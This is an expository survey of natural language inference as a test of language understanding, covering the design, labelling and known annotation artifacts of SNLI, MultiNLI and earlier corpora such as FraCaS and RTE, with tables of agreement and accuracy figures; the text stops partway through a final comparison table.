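# Natural language inference as a test of language understanding: from SNLI and MultiNLI to clinical and scientific corpora

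## What the task asks and why it was taken as a test of understanding

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one text, the hypothesis, is true, assuming that another text, the premise, is true. The answer is usually one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction means that it is false, and neutral means that it may or may not be true. Older work calls the task recognising textual entailment (RTE).

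The task matters mainly as a test of whether machines understand language. Stanford researchers released SNLI, a corpus of more than half a million labelled pairs, in 2015, and New York University researchers released MultiNLI in 2017. For several years researchers treated scores on both as a leading measure of language understanding, until others showed that a program could guess many of the labels without reading the premise. Since then researchers have tried to fix the test and built similar corpora from doctors' notes, clinical trial reports and research papers.

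*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reprints this SNLI premise: "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog". The hypothesis "A woman is on the phone" is an entailment. "A woman is walking her dog" is neutral, since the premise leaves open whose dog it is and whether the two are out for a walk. "A woman is sleeping" is a contradiction, but only if both sentences are about the same woman at the same moment, since otherwise both could be true.

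That assumption is hard to make precise. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SNLI, gives the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different ones. Always assuming a single event would absurdly make "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradict a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court, while never assuming one would leave almost no contradictions except those involving broad universal claims. The three labels therefore aren't fully defined until someone decides what the two texts jointly describe.

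### Strict entailment and what a reader would infer

In logic and linguistics, sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every model in which A is true. A model is a formal representation of one way things could be. If B is false in even one model where A is true, A does not entail B, however likely B is.

The RTE challenges, a series of public competitions that began in 2005, used a looser standard. According to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), Ido Dagan and the other organisers held that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical person would infer from the text that the hypothesis is true. The annotation guidelines for the first challenge, which Poliak quotes, require that the text fully entail the hypothesis, but they also count as true any inference that is "very probable (but not completely certain)".

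*Natural Language Inference*, MacCartney's 2009 Stanford dissertation, illustrates the gap between what readers infer and what strictly follows. In one example, the premise says that several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow more than expected, and the hypothesis is "Some of the companies in the poll reported cost increases". Most readers accept the hypothesis, but it isn't a logical consequence of the premise, because the airlines might have seen their costs rise without reporting it. MacCartney also describes a test by Johan Bos and Katja Markert of a system that translates sentences into logic and searches for proofs. On the first RTE test set, the system found a proof for fewer than 4% of the problems, and a quarter of those proofs were wrong. That low figure combines several causes. Some inferences weren't strict, some needed background facts that nobody had written down as axioms,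 and translating ordinary English into logic is very hard.

Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch objected to the loose definition in 2005. By Poliak's account, they preferred the name "textual inference" because the RTE examples called for more than entailment. Some required conventional implicature, which is what a word conveys beyond what it asserts (as "but" signals a contrast). Others required conversational implicature, which is what a hearer infers by assuming that the speaker is being helpful (as "some" suggests "not all"). Others required knowledge of the world, sometimes a great deal of it, that not every competent speaker has. The objection is strong if the test is meant to show why a system fails. A system may get such an item wrong because it handles logic poorly, misses what is implied in conversation, or lacks a fact about geography, and a single label for all of these items doesn't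 distinguish between the causes.

Christopher Manning of Stanford replied in 2006. Poliak notes that Manning also thought "entailment" a poor word for a task so far from the technical notion, but still wanted the broad task. *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), the abstract of a talk that April, describes the task as drawing conclusions from any piece of text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that takes. Manning wanted this because people want search engines and question answering systems to make inferences that a logician would refuse. The lecture slides *(TREC-style) Question Answering systems and Textual Inference* (Manning, 2008) include a passage that gives a best estimate of about 1,100 giant pandas in the wild, living in up to 32 separate populations, mostly in Sichuan. The slides mark the hypothesis that there are about 1,100 wild pandas in China as true and the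 hypothesis that there are 32 as false. Strictly, an estimate of 1,100 pandas doesn't entail that there are 1,100, but a question answering system that withheld the answer for that reason would be useless.

Manning's side won in practice. The instructions for SNLI told writers to use the photo caption "and what you know about the world". The objection persisted, though. In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020), three annotators with training in formal semantics and pragmatics searched 200 MultiNLI pairs for implicatures and for presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted (as "her brother" takes for granted that she has one). At least two of them agreed on only 8 presupposition pairs and 3 implicature pairs. Judging by that sample, a MultiNLI score carries very little information about two of the kinds of inference that linguists most wanted kept separate.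 *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) split the entailment label into explicit entailments, which the wording of the premise expresses, and implied ones, which require a further step from shared context. Six NLI experts labelled pairs under this scheme, and their majority label matched the intended one for 96% of the explicit and 94% of the implied entailments. So experts, at least, can draw roughly the line the critics asked for when their instructions focus on it.

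### The small corpora before 2015

The earliest of the well-known test sets used plain sentences and strict inferences. A European consortium of linguists called FraCaS wrote its 346 problems by hand between 1993 and 1996 to cover nine areas of meaning, from quantifiers and plurals to verbs such as "believe". The original problems put the hypothesis as a question with the answer yes, no or don't know, and MacCartney turned the questions into statements. The four problems below come from MacCartney's selection, with the answers replaced by the corresponding labels.

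| Area | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | At most ten commissioners spend time at home. | At most ten commissioners spend a lot of time at home. | Entailment |
| Plurals | Either Smith, Jones or Anderson signed the contract. | Jones signed the contract. | Neutral |
| Time | In March 1993 APCOM founded ITEL. | ITEL existed in 1992. | Contradiction |
| Attitudes | Smith believed that ITEL had won the contract in 1992. | ITEL won the contract in 1992. | Neutral |

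About 45% of the FraCaS problems have more than one premise, and one has five. The answer is "yes" for 59% of the problems, "don't know" for 28% and "no" for 10%. The rest have answers that don't fit any of the three.

The RTE organisers used real text, taking their premises largely from newswire and their problems from applications such as question answering, information extraction and machine translation. Premises averaged 25 words in the first challenge and 39 in the fourth, while hypotheses shrank from 11 words to 7. For the first three years the only answers were yes and no, in equal numbers. The fourth challenge, in 2008, added an optional task of separating contradictions from hypotheses that were merely unsupported. People agreed with one another on 91 to 96% of the problems in the first challenge, while systems scored between 50 and 59%, where random guessing would score 50%. Scores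 rose in later years, but some of the improvement came from easier tests. MacCartney ran the same simple word-matching program on each test set and found the second about 4% easier than the first and the third about 9% easier.

None of these sets was big enough to train a neural network. Bowman and colleagues put the RTE sets at fewer than a thousand examples each, which fits the portions available to developers: 576 problems in the first year and 800 in each of the next two. SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), a corpus for a 2014 shared task, raised the number of training pairs to 4,500, but its partly automatic generation left spurious patterns in the data. The best systems in that task also relied heavily on extra features and reasoning components.

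A few hundred examples are too few to train a neural network on this task. The 800 development problems of the second RTE challenge, at roughly 36 words each, contain about 29,000 words of running text, which is fewer than the number of different words in SNLI (37,026). A neural network has to learn, largely from the pairs themselves, how each word and each way of combining words affects the label. It learns by adjusting a very large number of internal values, so with only 800 pairs it can memorise the answers instead. SNLI, with 570,152 pairs, was about a hundred times larger than any earlier resource of its type, and it allowed Bowman and colleagues to train a neural network that performed competitively on the task for the first time.

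### How systems are scored, and what kinds there are

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the system's label matches the gold label, which is the label treated as correct, usually because most annotators chose it. An accuracy means little without the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always answering with the most frequent label. With three labels in nearly equal numbers, the baseline is close to a third. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), which introduced MultiNLI, reports baselines of 34.3% on SNLI and about 36% on MultiNLI. Merging neutral and contradiction into a single "not entailed" label raises the SNLI baseline to 66%. An accuracy of 70% on SNLI would therefore be respectable with three labels but only four points above the baseline with two.

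When some labels are more common than others, researchers often report macro F1 instead of accuracy. For each label, precision is the share of the system's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of pairs with that gold label that the system labels correctly. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A program that answered yes to every FraCaS problem would have an accuracy of 59%, but its F1 would be about 0.74 for yes and zero for the other two answers, giving a macro F1 of about 0.25.

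Annotators sometimes agree by chance, and kappa corrects for this. It is calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Bowman and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two annotators) of 0.70 for SNLI. With three labels about equally common, chance agreement is about one third, so a kappa of 0.70 means that two annotators picked the same label about 80% of the time.

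One of the few main kinds of system tested on this task is the word-count classifier, which learns a weight for each word that occurs. Bowman and colleagues built one with a feature for every word and two-word sequence in the hypothesis, and for pairs of words, one from each sentence, with the same part of speech. It also used a few measures of length and overlap. It reached 78.2% on the SNLI test set.

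An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a vector (a list of numbers) after each word. In the simplest set-up, one vector represents the premise and one represents the hypothesis, and another network compares them and predicts the label.

Transformers, which displaced LSTMs from about 2018, relate every word of the input to every other and usually process the premise and hypothesis together. Developers first train a transformer to predict missing or upcoming words in a large amount of ordinary text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled pairs. A prompted language model is usually also a transformer, but it is not fine-tuned for the task. The user writes out the question and the pair, and the model generates an answer. In few-shot prompting, the user also includes a few solved examples.

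### The argument that inference tests understanding

Two years before the first RTE challenge, Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues argued in *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding* that inference could serve as a measure of understanding. They started from the sentences "No civilians were killed in the Najaf suicide bombing" and "Two civilians died in the Najaf suicide bombing". Anyone who understands both can see that they conflict, so the researchers called detecting entailment and contradiction a "minimal, necessary criterion" of understanding. They said explicitly that it isn't sufficient, because understanding a text also means knowing what the world would have to be like for the text to be true, and comparing texts with each other doesn't measure that directly.

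They also consider whether entailment might be only a symptom of understanding, and so a poor measure of it. Curing measles clears up the spots, but clear skin is a poor measure of a cure because spots can also be bleached or covered with make-up. They give two answers. The first is that, intuitively, drawing inferences seems to be part of understanding. The second is that in standard logic the ability to prove one sentence from another is tied to the ability to relate both to models of the world, so success with texts contributes to success with the world. The second answer holds for a system built on logic, as theirs was, but it gives no assurance about a classifier that has learned to choose among three labels, since nothing in such a classifier need correspond to a model of anything.

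Entailment also appealed as a test because it doesn't depend on any particular application. When a flight-booking system responds correctly, it can be hard to tell whether it understood the request or merely had few actions to choose from. One can judge whether one sentence follows from another without knowing how the answer will be used. But the judgment can still require knowledge of the world. Someone who doesn't know that belladonna and deadly nightshade are the same plant will miss that an instruction to uproot one is an instruction to uproot the other. Condoravdi and colleagues reasonably call this a failure of botany rather than language, but it still lowers the test score.

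Williams and colleagues put the argument for large NLI corpora in what became its standard form. Translation, dialogue and question answering all require language understanding, but they also require other difficult skills, such as producing long, coherent output, so a poor score could reflect a failure at either. In NLI the output is one of three labels, so they argue that the only hard part left is working out what the sentences mean. This includes handling word meaning, quantifiers, coreference (which expressions pick out the same thing), tense, belief, modality (what may or must be the case) and ambiguity. Bowman and colleagues had earlier called entailment and contradiction central to every aspect of meaning, and they too wanted to use NLI as a general test of how systems represent meaning.

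Two examples from Manning's slides show why the list is needed. If the army acknowledged that interrogators had desecrated the Koran, it follows that they did. If *Newsweek* retracted its report of that acknowledgement, it no longer follows, although the words of the hypothesis appear in the same order in both premises. Verbs that take a whole clause as their object, such as "acknowledge" and "believe", are not rare. Condoravdi and colleagues found at least one in 453 of the 1,586 sentences in 100 repair tips for printers and copiers.

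Hardly anyone disputes that a system that understands language must be able to recognise what follows from what. A bad score is therefore evidence against understanding, though it may also reflect gaps in knowledge. Treating a good score as proof of understanding requires the stronger claim that any system with this ability understands language. MacCartney finds that claim "difficult to embrace", arguing that real understanding also means producing consequences, and that grasping what a speaker means, as opposed to what the sentence means, takes much more than semantics.

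But the early arguments mostly overlooked a weaker link than either, the one between a high score on a given corpus and even the ability to recognise inferences. Whether the score shows that ability depends on the pairs in the corpus. The airline example is a valid inference, but MacCartney points out that a program with no grasp of it would probably get it right by matching words, such as "companies" to "airlines" and "increases" to "grow", until most of the hypothesis was covered. The same program can't tell "Booth shot Lincoln" from "Lincoln shot Booth".

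The first results on the large corpora should have been a warning on this point. One system that Williams and colleagues tested represents each sentence as the sum of its word vectors. Because a sum is the same in any order, the system can't distinguish "A shot B" from "B shot A". It scored 80.6% on SNLI, while an LSTM that reads the words in sequence, in both directions, scored 81.5%. On MultiNLI, which has longer and more varied sentences, the gap was wider but still only about two points, at roughly 65% against 67%. The *Newsweek* pair and half of FraCaS suggest that word order matters to inference, so most of the pairs these systems got right probably didn't require it. Some pairs don't even require the premise, since Poliak notes that a model shown only the hypothesis can reach double the majority-class baseline on SNLI.

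## How the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs were written and labelled

SNLI is an elicited corpus, meaning that people wrote its hypotheses on request, one for each label. Bowman and colleagues took the premises from Flickr30k, which has about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Paid workers had written these captions for an earlier project. The captions say literally what each photograph shows, whereas a photographer might have written "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula".

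About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small tasks for small payments, then saw the captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions illustrated this with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

- "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true, because dogs are animals and fields are outdoors.
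- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true. The original caption mentions no stick and doesn't give the dogs' age.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false, because, as the instructions explain, the dogs can't be running and sitting at once.

Bowman and colleagues hid the photos so that the label would depend on the text alone. A worker who could see the photo might have written a caption that wrongly described it but was compatible with the original caption.

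Asking workers for one sentence of each kind kept the three labels in equal numbers, but it also encouraged writing habits that can reveal the label. Workers earned about 16 cents a task on average, according to *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations* (Bowman, 2016), a Stanford dissertation that describes the corpus more fully. A list of frequently asked questions included an instruction not to reuse one sentence for many captions, which a few workers had done. Most hypotheses were around seven words long, while the premises averaged 14. Of the 570,152 pairs, 550,152 are for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing, and no Flickr30k caption appears in more than one of these sets.

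### Whether the two sentences describe the same thing

The third dog caption is false only if the pets on the couch are the dogs in the field. The example of the boats that sank in the Pacific and the Atlantic has the same coreference problem, which also affects entailment. Bowman and colleagues give the example of "A tourist visited New York" and "A tourist visited the city". The second sentence follows from the first if "the city" means New York, but the pair is neutral if it could be another city.

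The SICK team had already met this difficulty with its 2014 corpus. Its annotators decided that a sentence about a woman wearing an Egyptian headdress didn't contradict one about a woman wearing an Indian headdress, since a single scene could contain both women. The team suggested that pictures might encourage people to read both sentences as describing the same individuals.

SNLI gets much of that effect by telling workers that both sentences are captions for one photo. A worker who reads "A dog is lying in the grass" can assume that the dog is the most prominent thing in the photo and probably the only dog, and can then write a false caption about that dog. The boat sentences also clearly contradict each other when read as captions, because a photo of a sinking boat shows one place, which can't be both the Pacific and the Atlantic. *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, a blog post (Bowman,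 2016), credits the captions with providing a logically consistent definition of contradiction that untrained workers could apply without an annotation manual.

Under this definition, unrelated sentences still contradict each other, as with the sandwich and the Supreme Court. Captions are similar enough to one another that this happens only occasionally. In a sample of 100 test pairs, Bowman found three whose hypotheses arguably had nothing to do with their premises, and all three were labelled contradiction. One of them pairs a premise about a man playing the saxophone in the street with the hypothesis "A woman is flying crosscountry".

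A bigger problem is that a system trained on SNLI learns to treat the two sentences as describing the same scene, even when they don't. Bowman and colleagues trained an LSTM on SNLI and tested it on SICK, where it scored 46.7%, below the 56.7% it would have scored by always answering "neutral". It labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, which the researchers suspected was due to subtle differences in how the two projects had presented the labelling task. But when they trained the same network further on SICK's own pairs, it reached 80.8%, against 71.3% for a network trained on SICK alone.

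Ten years later, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, measured the same effect in fact-checking, where the text a search engine finds may be unrelated to the claim. They start with an SNLI pair. The premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose contradiction. Without the assumption of a shared scene, the pair would probably be neutral, because the two sentences could describe different cars.

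Chen and colleagues then collected 1,143 pairs of a factual claim and a Wikipedia sentence, nearly all from articles on some other subject, and judged 905 of them neutral. A transformer fine-tuned on SNLI alone recognised only 22% of the neutral pairs, and fewer than one in ten of its contradiction labels were correct. With MultiNLI alone, it recognised 42% of the neutral pairs, and 11% of its contradiction labels were correct. These results overstate how often such systems fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose pairs that another NLI model had already labelled entailment or contradiction. But the training data seems to be part of the cause. The researchers retrained a model built on a mixture of five corpora, leaving out the entailment and contradiction pairs whose two sentences shared very few words, because they suspected that many of those labels depended on the assumption.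 The share of neutral pairs it recognised rose from 54% to 69%.

SNLI's convention for labelling contradictions is now used for more than descriptions of photographs. Under the annotation guidelines for Hebrew in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), a hypothesis is a contradiction if it reverses a fact stated in the premise, even if the two differ by a single word. The paper traces this convention to the way SNLI collected captions and notes that it has no basis in a written rule.

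### How other workers checked the labels

Bowman and colleagues sent about 57,000 pairs, a tenth of the corpus, to four more workers each, who chose one of the three labels without seeing the original. Some early workers guessed at random, so the researchers deleted their work and restricted the task to about 30 trusted workers. The researchers had also labelled one task in every 250 themselves, and they paid a one-dollar bonus for each matching answer.

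The judges' instructions, which Bowman reproduces, define the labels by which photos the captions could fit. The second caption is definitely correct if every photo that fits the first also fits the second, and definitely incorrect if none does. The definition of "definitely correct" closely resembles the logical definition of entailment, with photos in place of models. The accompanying example is looser, because it labels "A puppy is playing with yarn" definitely incorrect given "A kitten with spots is playing with yarn", though a photo could easily show a kitten and a puppy playing together. The label follows only if the judge assumes that both captions describe the photo's one main animal.

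Each checked pair then had five labels, one from the writer and one from each of four judges. A label chosen by at least three of these five people became the gold label. For the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", the writer and two judges chose neutral, one judge chose entailment and one chose contradiction, so the gold label is neutral. Pairs without a majority stayed in the published corpus, but researchers normally leave them out of training and testing.

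| Measure | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All five labels the same | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual labels that match the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Individual labels that match the writer's label | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| Gold label matches the writer's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Gold label differs from the writer's label | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| No gold label | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The 89.0% in the second row overstates agreement because the gold label is derived from the individual labels, so any pair with a gold label has at least three of its five labels matching it. The kappa avoids this problem. It was 0.70 overall, with 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and only 0.60 for neutral. Neutral can be confused with either of the other labels, since a judge may call a very likely hypothesis an entailment or a very unlikely one a contradiction, as happened with the fairy costume. Bowman and colleagues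 thought that the disagreement reflected both careless work and real uncertainty about what follows from ordinary sentences. Later studies examined that question by collecting 100 labels per pair.

The checking covered every development and test pair, but about 93% of the training pairs have only the label that the writer was asked to write for. If the checked pairs are typical, a majority of five people would not have supported that label for about 9% of the unchecked pairs. So a system learns from somewhat noisier labels than the ones it is tested on.

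### What the first systems learned from SNLI

The word-count classifier scored 78.2% on the SNLI test set, slightly better than the 77.6% of the first LSTM that Bowman and colleagues trained. A network that only added up word vectors scored 75.3%. The classifier depended heavily on particular words, and scored 50.4% when it was limited to measures of length and overlap.

The model learned some patterns specific to photographs. When the researchers trained it on 100 pairs, its strongest features included a link from "playing" in the premise to "outside" in the hypothesis. That is a reasonable guess for Flickr30k because most of its scenes are outdoors, but not for playing in general. Every model they tested also accepted "A man bit a dog" as following from a caption in which a German shepherd bites a man wearing padded arm protection.

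Many SNLI pairs require more than matching words. Bowman counted 49 pairs in a sample of 100 test pairs that depended on common sense about the world. In one, the premise describes two children in tan coats embracing, and the hypothesis "Two kids are running down a highway" contradicts it. To see why, a reader has to know that people who embrace face each other, that people run in the direction they face, and that two people holding each other can't go in two directions. If the children were only holding hands, the pair might be neutral. The kind of logical reasoning tested in FraCaS was much rarer. Only four of the 100 pairs replaced one quantifier with another, such as "three" with "some", and all four also involved other changes.

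### MultiNLI and its ten kinds of text

Williams and colleagues objected that SNLI takes all its premises from captions, which describe visible scenes in short, simple sentences. As a result, it has very little language about belief, time or what may or should happen. Verbs such as "know" and "believe" and modal verbs such as "can" and "should" each occur in fewer than 1% of its development pairs. They also thought SNLI had become too easy to show differences between good systems. ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model), an LSTM-based network that compares the two sentences word by word, scored 86.7% when trained on SNLI. That was close to the best result at the time and only a little below the 89.0% of individual human labels that match the gold label.

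MultiNLI has about 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten sources of written and spoken American English and average 22 words. Belief verbs occur in 19% of its development pairs and modal verbs in 28%. Negation occurs in 31%, compared with 5% in SNLI.

Williams and colleagues collected the hypotheses in nearly the same way, from 387 workers on a different platform. For non-fiction, they told workers that the line would describe "a situation or event" and asked for one sentence that was definitely correct about it, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Both sentences in a pair are thus about a situation or event instead of a photo. They used five versions of the prompt: one for five non-fiction genres, one for the two kinds of conversation, and one each for fiction, letters and the report on the September 11 attacks.

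The researchers had expected trouble with coreference, because a sentence from a government report doesn't describe a scene the reader can picture. After testing the prompts on workers and revising them, they were surprised to get agreement almost identical to SNLI's, as the table above shows. They concluded that the annotators shared a single definition of the task. The figures support that, but people can also agree because they fill in missing context in the same way. One premise from a face-to-face conversation is "Met my first girlfriend that way", and the hypothesis is "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". Three of the four judges called this a contradiction and one called it neutral. Neither line makes clear what "that way" refers to or what "later" is later than.

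### The matched and mismatched tests

Only five of the ten genres appear in the MultiNLI training set. The matched test uses new pairs from those five, and the mismatched test uses pairs from the other five. Williams and colleagues included the mismatched test to find out whether a system could handle kinds of text it hadn't seen in training. In the table below, agreement is the share of individual labels that match the gold label, and the last column gives ESIM's accuracy.

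| Genre | In training set | Agreement | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Yes | 89.4% | 73.0% |
| Government documents | Yes | 87.4% | 74.8% |
| *Slate* magazine articles | Yes | 87.1% | 67.9% |
| Telephone conversations | Yes | 88.3% | 72.2% |
| Travel guides | Yes | 89.9% | 73.7% |
| Report on the September 11 attacks | No | 90.1% | 71.9% |
| Face-to-face conversations | No | 89.5% | 71.2% |
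| Fundraising letters | No | 90.1% | 74.7% |
| Oxford University Press non-fiction | No | 88.1% | 71.7% |
| *Verbatim*, short pieces on language | No | 87.3% | 71.9% |

ESIM scored 72.3% on the matched test and 72.1% on the mismatched one. There were two other baselines, one that sums word vectors and one that processes words in order, and their scores on the two tests also differed by 0.3 points or less.

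These systems seem to have learned something about inference that doesn't depend on the kind of text. In *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) reported on a public MultiNLI competition in which the best single system scored 74.5% on matched pairs and 73.5% on mismatched ones. The best combination of several systems scored 74.9% on both. The organisers took these results to mean that the systems probably had fairly general ways of representing meaning.

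ESIM got its second-best score on fundraising letters. It would have done much worse on them if it had relied mainly on facts about travel guides or government documents.

But the comparison can't measure exactly how much a system loses on unfamiliar text, because the two halves may not be equally hard. ESIM's scores on the five training genres vary by almost seven points, and it scored lower on *Slate*, which it had trained on, than on any unseen genre. People also agreed slightly more often on the unseen genres, at about 89.0% on average against 88.4%. If the unseen genres are a little easier, the small gap could hide a real loss. One way to find out would be to train a second model on the unseen genres and see how much better it did on them.

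The unseen genres are also fairly similar to the training genres. A simple model trained only on telephone conversations scored 63% on face-to-face conversations, nearly a point better than on telephone conversations. More importantly, the mismatched test changes little except the source of the premises. The same group of workers wrote the hypotheses to fit the same three labels, and three of the five unseen genres used a prompt that workers had also used for training genres. A system that had picked up these workers' habits would do equally well on both tests without understanding the text in either.

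ESIM's scores on SNLI show what happens when more than the premise changes:

| ESIM trained on | SNLI test | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 86.7% | not reported | not reported |
| MultiNLI | 60.7% | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| MultiNLI and part of SNLI | 79.7% | 72.4% | 71.9% |

Trained only on MultiNLI, ESIM scored 60.7% on SNLI, 26 points below its score after training on SNLI. Difficult language can't explain the drop, because captions are simpler than most of ESIM's training text and the other systems also scored higher on SNLI than on MultiNLI. The cause may be that captions are a distinctive kind of text, or that SNLI used different workers and asked them to imagine a photo, but the table doesn't show which. A system can move between MultiNLI's genres with almost no visible loss in accuracy and still do badly on another corpus with the same three labels and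 a very similar method of collection.

Both teams expected the gap between matched and mismatched scores to widen as systems fitted the training genres more closely. It hadn't widened much by the following year. On the corpus's web page, *MultiNLI*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman list a best published result from 2018 of 82.1% on matched pairs and 81.4% on mismatched ones.

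## Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

The label of an NLI pair should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) gives the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool", which is an entailment if the premise describes two boys swimming in the pool and a contradiction if it describes two women swimming there.

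A hypothesis-only model is a classifier trained and tested on hypotheses with the premises removed. If it beats the majority-class baseline, the hypotheses must contain clues to their labels. Three research groups independently published this test in 2018, and all found strong clues in SNLI.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that represents a text by its words and two-word sequences.

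| Test set | Majority class | fastText, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Bowman and colleagues' word-count classifier scored 78.2% on SNLI with both sentences. Without the premise, fastText improved on the baseline by about three quarters as much. It also scored only 1.6 points lower on MultiNLI genres absent from its training data than on the genres it was trained on, which suggests that most of the clues come from the workers' writing habits rather than the subject matter.

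Single words seem to provide most of the clues to the label, since more powerful classifiers don't do much better than Naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Tsuchiya reached 63.3% on SNLI with Naive Bayes. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports 70.1% for BERT, an early transformer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports 61.6% for a small transformer that scored 89.4% when given both sentences.

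### The words that give the label away

Gururangan and colleagues attribute the clues to shortcuts workers took to write quickly. Workers could write a true caption by replacing a specific word with a general one, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" suggest entailment, as do vague quantities such as "at least". They could write one that might be true by adding a plausible detail, so adjectives such as "tall" and "sad" suggest neutral, as do clauses that give a cause or purpose. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and its neutral hypothesis adds that she is doing it "to help provide for her family".

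For false captions, many workers used negative words such as "nobody" and "no", and others wrote that someone was asleep. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, point out that most of the photos show people doing things, so a worker can contradict almost any caption with "sleeping" while barely thinking about the details. "Cat" is also a clue to contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

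Several of these habits match the example in the instructions, which describes two dogs running through a field. The true caption replaces "dogs" with "animals", omits the number and replaces the field with "outdoors". The caption that might be true adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and the false one puts the pets on a couch. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, examined about a third of SNLI's premises and found that 81% of the 477 uses of "couch" were in contradictions.

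Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. This is plausible for "animals" and "outdoors", but less certain for "couch". Román Jaimes found that "at home" and "watching tv" are even stronger clues to contradiction, at 93% and 94%, and neither phrase is in the example. Most of the photos were taken outdoors, so workers could easily write a false caption by describing something indoors.

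Hypothesis length is another clue to the label. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be longer because they add detail. Their median length is nine words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. The effect is weaker in MultiNLI.

### Measuring a clue with mutual information

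Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by p(word) gives a form that is easier to use:

PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(label given word) / p(label) ]

Suppose the three labels are equally common and 80% of a word's uses are in contradictions. The word's PMI with contradiction is then ln(0.8 / 0.333), or about 0.88. A word spread evenly over the labels has a PMI of 0, and the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10, for a word that occurs only in contradictions.

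A word that occurs once in the corpus also gets the maximum score for one label by chance. To prevent this, the researchers added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. A word with 10 uses, all in contradictions, is then treated as having 310 uses, 110 of them in contradictions, and its PMI falls from 1.10 to about 0.06. The PMI of common phrases hardly changes. Román Jaimes counted 3,737 uses of "is sleeping" in the SNLI training hypotheses, 86% of them in contradictions. Its PMI is 0.95 without the adjustment and about 0.90 with it.

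A word with a high PMI can still explain few of the correct guesses. None of SNLI's five strongest contradiction words occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. fastText reaches 67% by combining many clues, most of which cover few pairs, so deleting a handful of suspicious words wouldn't fix the corpus. The individual pairs are labeled correctly. "Nobody is in the pool" does contradict a caption about a boy in a pool. The problem is that "nobody" almost never occurs with the other two labels.

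### The same test on ten corpora

Poliak and colleagues trained an LSTM on the hypotheses of ten corpora, which they grouped as elicited, judged, or recast. The elicited corpora are SNLI and MultiNLI. In judged corpora, people only labeled the hypotheses, which came from elsewhere. In recast corpora, software converted annotations from another language task into NLI pairs. The MultiNLI scores below are for the matched development set, and the others are for test sets.

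| Corpus | Hypotheses | Group | Pairs | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Captions written for each label | Elicited | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Sentences written for each label | Elicited | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Statements about participants in an event | Recast | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | School science answers turned into statements | Judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
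| JOCI | Machine-generated common-sense statements | Judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Sentences with one word replaced | Recast | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Sentences with a pronoun replaced by a noun | Recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
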